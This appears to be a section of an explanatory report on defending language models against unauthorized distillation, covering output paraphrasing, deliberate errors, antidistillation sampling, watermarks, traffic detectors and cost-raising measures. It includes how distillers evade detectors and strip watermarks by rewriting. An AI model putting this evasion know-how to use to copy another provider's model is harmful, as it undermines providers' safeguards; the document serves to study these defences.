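A provider could also change the answers before sending them. In DistillGuard, Jiang tested nine ways of changing or shortening them. The teacher was Qwen3-14B with its separate reasoning mode switched off, so any working appeared in the answer. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on the teacher's answers to 3,000 mathematics problems, 3,000 programming problems and 4,000 general requests.

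Jiang measured the effect on customers by scoring the teacher's own answers before and after each change. If $S$ is the score on a test, the loss to customers is

$$1 - \frac{S_{\text{changed answers}}}{S_{\text{original answers}}}$$

The last column of the table averages this loss over three tests. The other columns show the student's scores on MATH-500, on the programming test HumanEval+, and on MT-Bench, in which a model rates conversations from 1 to 10.

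| Change to the answers | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | MT-Bench | Loss to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 0% |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | 3.0% |
| Moderate paraphrase | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 3.4% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 5% deliberately wrong | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 1.7% |
| 15% deliberately wrong | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 5.2% |
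| 30% deliberately wrong | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |
| Cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 1.4% |

Paraphrasing had no consistent effect on the student models, and the one trained on the most heavily paraphrased outputs had the best mathematics score. Paraphrasing did harm customers, because the paraphrasing model sometimes broke working code. The differences in the students' programming scores are too small to mean much. For example, the gap between 91.5% and 93.9% is four problems out of 164.

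Deliberate errors also hurt customers more than distillers. With 30% of the answers wrong, the teacher's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 78.4% to about 60%, while the student's fell by 1.2 points. The student did somewhat worse in conversation on MT-Bench, but this is weak evidence because the judge was the same 7-billion-weight model that the student started from.

Removing the working was the only method that had a large effect, and only on mathematics. Jiang suggests that programming skill survived because code contains much of its own reasoning. But the teacher's mathematics score also fell, from 78.4% to 12.6%. Deleting the working from a finished solution shouldn't change the final answer, so the procedure probably lost or garbled many of the answers too. If so, some of the student's decline came from bad answers rather than missing reasoning. A provider that hides a separate reasoning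 trace can leave the answer intact, so its customers should lose much less than 31%.

A bigger problem with DistillGuard is that its student may not have gained anything from the teacher, in which case the experiment can't show whether a defence would remove such a gain. After training on unchanged answers, the student scored 67.8% on MATH-500. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov measured the same model at 71.2% before any such training, though the comparison is rough because they may have run the test differently.

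Jiang infers that any rewrite that preserves an answer's correctness and meaning will also preserve its value for training, but stresses that this is an observation, not a proof. The inference is plausible, though an experiment in which the student model clearly improved would be much better evidence for it.

### Designing text that misleads a student

Unlike paraphrasing, which changes the wording without regard to what a student model would learn from it, antidistillation sampling aims to produce text that worsens a student trained on it. The text should still be likely under the teacher model, so that customers get good answers. Savani and colleagues published the method in 2025.

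The provider doesn't have the rival's student, so it uses a small model of its own, called the proxy. Let $\theta$ be the proxy's weights and $\ell(\theta)$ its loss on some set of tasks, such as mathematics problems. A higher loss means worse performance. If the proxy trained on the next token $y$, its weights would move slightly in the direction that makes $y$ more likely. For a small step, its loss on the tasks would change in proportion to

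$$h(y) = \nabla \ell(\theta) \cdot \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x, y_{<i})$$

If $h(y)$ is positive, learning $y$ would make the proxy worse at the tasks. The teacher then draws its next token with probability

$$P(y) \propto q(y \mid x, y_{<i})^{1/\tau} \, \exp\big(\lambda\, h(y)\big)$$

Here $q$ is the teacher's usual probability, $\tau$ is the temperature, and $\lambda$ determines how much answer quality the provider gives up. With $\lambda = 0$, the teacher generates text normally.

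In the tea sentence, suppose learning "mug" would harm the proxy and $\lambda h$ adds 1 to the logit of "mug". At a temperature of 1, the probability of "mug" rises from 12% to 27%, while "bucket" stays at about half a percent, so the sentence still makes sense. Over thousands of tokens, though, such choices could produce text that trains the proxy poorly.

Calculating $h$ separately for every token in the vocabulary would be slow. The method instead makes two slightly altered copies of the proxy, one with its weights moved a little in the direction of $\nabla\ell$ and one with them moved the opposite way. With a small number $\varepsilon$,

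$$h(y) \approx \frac{\log p_{\theta + \varepsilon \nabla \ell}(y \mid x, y_{<i}) - \log p_{\theta - \varepsilon \nabla \ell}(y \mid x, y_{<i})}{2\varepsilon}$$

The provider has to run these two small models for each token in addition to the teacher. Whether this helps depends on whether training on the text would affect the rival's student much as it would affect the proxy, which the provider can't check.

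In another method, DOGe (defensive output generation), the provider retrains the teacher's last layer so that its answers remain good for customers but become less useful for training a proxy student. The retrained teacher generates text at its normal speed.

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) propose rewriting reasoning traces to make them less useful for training. The teacher generates its reasoning normally, and the provider modifies it before sending it out. Like paraphrasing, trace rewriting rewords finished text, but it uses a prompt designed to hinder learning.

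### A benchmark of ten defences

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, tested these three methods and seven other defences under matched conditions. The other defences were three traffic detectors, three ways of marking text so that a student inherits the mark, and a test that compares a suspect's answers with the teacher's.

The defence tests used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the teacher and Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, as the student. Most other experiments used Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. Each method could send the teacher 1,000 queries, except in experiments that varied this number. Four fifths of the shared question pool came from real chatbot conversations, and the rest from eleven public datasets.

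The researchers judged each kind of defence by its own aim, without combining the results into one score. For defences that alter answers, they compared the student's accuracy on six tests with and without the defence, and measured how closely the student's text resembled the teacher's. For detectors, they counted how many batches of extraction queries and how many batches of harmless queries each one flagged. For the remaining defences, they checked whether a test could tell distilled students from other models.

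The benchmark covers six extraction methods, but the researchers tested the defences against at most three of them. SeqKD trains the student directly on the teacher's answers. SODA adds a stage that trains the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. QEDKS generates its own questions, including follow-ups to earlier answers. The table shows the students' average accuracy.

| Extraction method | Unaltered answers | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
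|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| SODA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |

Antidistillation sampling had the largest effect, lowering the QEDKS student's score by 3.5 points. It hardly affected the SeqKD student, and the SODA student scored slightly higher with it. Trace rewriting was the only method that lowered all three students' scores, but each fell by less than a point, and differences that small could easily be due to chance. Liu and colleagues think an alteration that disrupts one training method may not disrupt another.

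The benchmark doesn't measure how much the alterations harmed the answers for customers, so it can't show whether lowering one kind of student's score by 3.5 points would justify that harm.

The traffic detectors MMD and SEAT flagged all 20 batches of QEDKS questions. With SeqKD, whose questions came mostly from real conversations, MMD flagged no batches and SEAT flagged one. Two of the researchers, Liu and Dong, had also developed MMD, so they were reporting a failure of their own method. The false-positive rates are unreliable because the test had only four harmless batches, and the 25% rate for PRADA, a third detector, comes from a single batch.

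None of the three marking methods reliably left a mark that a test could find in the student. In one case, the test for Sander and colleagues' watermark gave practically the same p-value, about one in 40 million, for a QEDKS student trained on marked answers and one trained on unmarked answers. A provider relying on that test would have accused an innocent developer.

Chang and colleagues had much better results with watermarks, but all their student models were trained on watermarked mathematics text. A thousand answers on mixed subjects may be too few for a student model to learn the watermark.

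The last defence, DuFFin, checks how often a suspect model chooses the same answer as the teacher on 508 multiple-choice questions. The three distilled students agreed with the teacher on 25% to 47% of the questions, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a control that was not distilled from the teacher, agreed on about 70%. The control's higher agreement is probably because Alibaba made both it and the teacher.

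Liu and colleagues also tested whether a distiller could remove a mark by rewriting the answers before training, either with a paraphrasing model or by translating them into French and back. The signal from Sander and colleagues' watermark was weaker after rewriting, but it hadn't been statistically significant before. The experiment therefore can't show whether rewriting would hide an otherwise detectable mark.

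It does show that rewriting the teacher's outputs can make the student worse. With that watermark, the student's accuracy fell from 58.1% to 56.1% after paraphrasing and to 48.6% after translation. In both cases, the student also wrote less like the teacher.

None of the ten defences worked across the extraction methods, unless trace rewriting's reductions of less than a point count. But these students, too, may have learned little from the answers. In the Llama experiments, the SeqKD student scored 60.7% after 100 answers, 61.1% after 1,000 and 60.5% after 10,000. If training on a hundred times as many answers made no difference, altering the answers probably wouldn't make much difference either.

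Small open models are useful for finding basic failures. If a test can't distinguish marked from unmarked training data with a student model of 7 billion weights, nobody should use it to accuse a company without much better evidence. Small models are less useful for estimating how much a defence would slow a strong rival. MiniMax alone had over 13 million exchanges with Claude, and rivals want long reasoning traces from the best models, while these teachers gave ordinary answers.

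The effect on a frontier model could be larger or smaller. The harm might build up over a long trace, which contains more tokens for antidistillation sampling to alter. But rivals can continue training with reinforcement learning, and Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues report that much of the protection then disappears.

### Altering answers only for suspects

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend altering responses to suspected distillers. This would spare most customers, but a provider that acted on weak evidence would still alter responses to many innocent ones. In the earlier invented example, more than four in five of the flagged accounts were innocent.

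The effect on a wrongly suspected customer depends on how the provider alters the output. Antidistillation sampling might only make the wording slightly strange. Deliberate errors could put a wrong dose into a hospital's records or a security flaw into a company's software. The customer may never find out, because the provider has to keep the alteration secret to mislead distillers.

Errors in a model's answers also do little to hinder distillers, who can discard wrong answers to problems with known solutions. Customers often can't spot the errors because they don't know the answer. In DistillGuard, even a student trained on unfiltered answers lost only 1.2 points in mathematics, while the teacher's answers became 18 points less accurate for customers.

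Providers have a reasonable case for altering outputs secretly, because distillers quickly replace banned accounts but keep paying for bad data if they don't notice the alteration. But a provider with strong enough evidence to justify giving someone false answers could also ban the account. When the evidence is weaker, the provider could keep the answers correct but stop returning reasoning summaries or lower the account's usage limit, and explain how to appeal. A distiller would learn that the provider had noticed it, but an innocent customer would have a chance to object.

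### Raising the cost

Providers can also leave the answers alone and make it more expensive to collect many of them. A simple formula shows how different measures affect the cost:

$$\text{cost per useful output} = \frac{p + c/L}{s}$$

Here $p$ is the price of a request, $c$ is the cost of setting up an account, $L$ is the number of requests the account can send before the provider closes it, and $s$ is the share of requests that produce something useful. Identity checks raise $c$, and faster bans lower $L$. A limit on requests per day also lowers $L$ if the provider usually closes accounts after a fixed time.

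Suppose, using invented numbers, that a request costs 2 cents, a fraudulent account costs $5, and each account lasts for 500 requests. If every answer is useful, each answer costs 3 cents, and 16 million answers cost $480,000. An identity check that raised the cost of an account to $50 would bring the total to about $1.9 million, as would banning accounts after 50 requests instead of 500. That expense might deter a small start-up, but probably not a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

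For hidden reasoning, the success rate matters much more. At 3 cents per attempt, a trace costs about 6 cents if 54% of attempts succeed and $15 if 0.2% do. A million traces would then cost $15 million instead of about $56,000, assuming OpenAI's test results apply to real attackers and to single attempts. Anthropic charges for blocked requests, so failed attempts cost money too.

Both companies also close accounts in bulk. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable. Anthropic sometimes bans accounts less than two hours after a campaign starts, KultureGeek reports. Anthropic also gives up some sales by blocking this traffic. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks.

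Higher prices are less targeted because they apply to every customer. The insurer that summarises 50,000 claims a day would pay more for each one, while a distiller with stolen payment cards might pay nothing. Lower usage limits would also affect the insurer before they affected someone with thousands of accounts. A provider can raise the limit for customers it has verified, but this works better for established companies than for new ones.

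Under OpenAI rules in force since 20 November, anyone who offers third parties direct access to its models needs approval first, 日本時事新聞 reports. The rules also forbid using the models to produce, grade or select training data for a competing model, even on someone else's behalf. Distillers who already use fake accounts will ignore the rules, but the approval requirement lets OpenAI cut off an unapproved reseller without proving that any of the reseller's customers is distilling.

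APIs that return numerical scores allow finer control. If the provider adds fresh random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each score, someone who asks the same question $n$ times and averages the results still has a typical error of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

When a developer adds noise to a model's scores, someone copying the model needs a hundred times as many queries to reduce the error to a tenth. The noise also makes each score less accurate for ordinary customers, so it can't be large. It can slow down someone copying a small classifier, but it doesn't protect the text of a language model's answers.

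A company like SenseTime that buys saved conversations avoids most of these obstacles, because other people have already paid for the answers and passed any identity checks. The provider could make those answers more expensive only by charging the original users more.
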